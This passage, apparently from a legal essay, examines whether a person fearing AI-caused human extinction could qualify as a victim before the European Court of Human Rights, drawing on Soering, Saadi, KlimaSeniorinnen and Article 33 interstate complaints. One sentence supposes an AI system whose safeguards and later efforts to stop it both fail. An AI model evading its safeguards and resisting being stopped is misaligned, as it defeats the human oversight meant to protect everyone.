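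The British limits do not bind the Strasbourg court, and engineers normally apply them to factories and chemical plants whose failures they can study. Nobody can estimate the risk of extinction from AI nearly as well. The calculation shows that sharing a danger with everyone does not make a person's own stake in it small, but a judge could not use it to determine whether the danger is really 1 percent.

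The Court also requires evidence of the "likelihood" of a future violation, and a regulator's limit is much lower than anything most people would call likely. On the illustrative figure, the teacher has a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI extinction in the next ten years. She could reply that "likelihood" does not always mean more likely than not. In *Saadi v Italy* (2008), a deportation case, Britain argued that a person who threatened national security should have to show that ill-treatment was more likely than not. The Court rejected that standard and asked only whether he faced a real risk of ill-treatment. But judges in deportation cases can study how a particular country treats its prisoners. Accepting a 1 percent risk that rests on expert opinion would be a considerable step beyond that.

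### When no relatives survive

When a victim has died, a close relative can usually bring the case, as the Osman family and the relatives of people killed at Beslan did. This would be possible after most AI catastrophes. If an engineered virus killed one person in ten, it would leave millions of bereaved relatives, and a judgment for one of them might help prevent a second outbreak.

Human extinction would leave no relatives, judges or governments. If the Court had to wait for the violation, it could therefore never consider the complaint. This removes the usual justification for making an applicant wait, although it does not show that the danger is real.

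*Soering*, the death row case, is the best precedent for hearing a claim about catastrophic AI risk before any harm occurs. The European Court of Human Rights heard Mr Soering's complaint before Britain extradited him. It explains in its summary on potential victims that the protection against inhuman treatment would not otherwise have been effective. Yet if Britain had extradited him, he would probably have spent years on death row and could have complained about Britain's decision from his cell. Someone who fears extinction has a stronger argument for an early hearing, because she could not complain later.

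Her case is weaker than Mr Soering's in other respects, because Britain had already ordered his extradition. The Court has kept close to this pattern since, accepting people whose extradition proceedings are still pending but not people whose extradition the state has refused. It has also let the J. Paul Getty Trust complain about an Italian confiscation order before anyone had enforced it. In each case the Court accepted, officials were doing something about the applicant or the applicant's property.

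No government has decided to let AI kill the teacher. For the teacher to die this way, a company would have to build a sufficiently dangerous system, and both its safeguards and everyone's later attempts to stop the system would have to fail. The remedy is also less simple than in Mr Soering's case, where Britain could protect him from death row by not extraditing him.

Irreparable harm alone is also not enough. Every death is irreparable, yet the Court requires people who fear for their lives to prove that the threat is serious. The Dutch petitioners against nuclear weapons also relied on *Soering*, but did not persuade the UN Human Rights Committee. An applicant who fears harm from AI would do best to use *Soering* to explain why she cannot wait, and to prove the risk in some other way.

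### Whether the judges could change the rule

Article 34 of the Convention lets the Court hear "any person" who claims to be the victim of a violation. It does not require that person to be in more danger than other people. The ban on an *actio popularis*, a claim brought in the public interest by someone not personally affected, does not necessarily rule out such a claim either, since extinction would affect everyone personally. The Convention's text does require a connection between the state's failure and the applicant. In 2024, the judges added a requirement for climate change cases that the applicant also stand out from the rest of the population, because they were worried about the number of potential applicants and the separation of powers.

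The European Court of Human Rights could revise its test for who counts as a victim. It has warned that an excessively formal approach to victim status would make Convention rights "ineffectual and illusory". In the climate case *KlimaSeniorinnen*, outside lawyers argued that the Court should be able to recognise victims even when a failure affects virtually the whole population. The Court chose a narrower test for individuals and made an exception for associations instead, but it did not say that the Convention ruled out the broader approach.

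The Court could revise its rule without admitting every claim about the end of the world. For example, it could accept a shared danger as personal only if the danger threatens the applicant's life, independent experts take it seriously, and nobody could bring the complaint afterwards. Extinction-level AI risk might meet these conditions, but most disagreements about government policy would not. If thousands of people then applied, the Court could decide one case and adjourn the rest, as it did with the complaints about waste in Italy.

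The Court has shown little sign of wanting to relax its victim requirement. Peters notes that the number of inadmissible climate cases is growing, and attributes this largely to the Court's restrictive reading of that requirement. Judges who will not relax it for climate change, where rising temperatures and deaths have already been measured, are unlikely to relax it first for AI. If they did, the teacher could bring a claim even though everyone else is in the same danger, but she would still have to convince them that the danger is real and imminent.

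Under Article 33, any member state can complain about "any alleged breach" of the Convention by another without being a victim itself. In *Klass*, the European Court of Human Rights explained that the general interest in having states keep to the Convention is enough to make such a case admissible. Austria could in theory complain that France was failing to protect lives from AI, without identifying anyone who faced more danger than the rest. It would still have to prove that France had breached its duty. Governments have used this procedure only a few dozen times since the 1950s, often over wars and occupations, and a government doing little about AI itself would have an obvious reason not to bring such a case.
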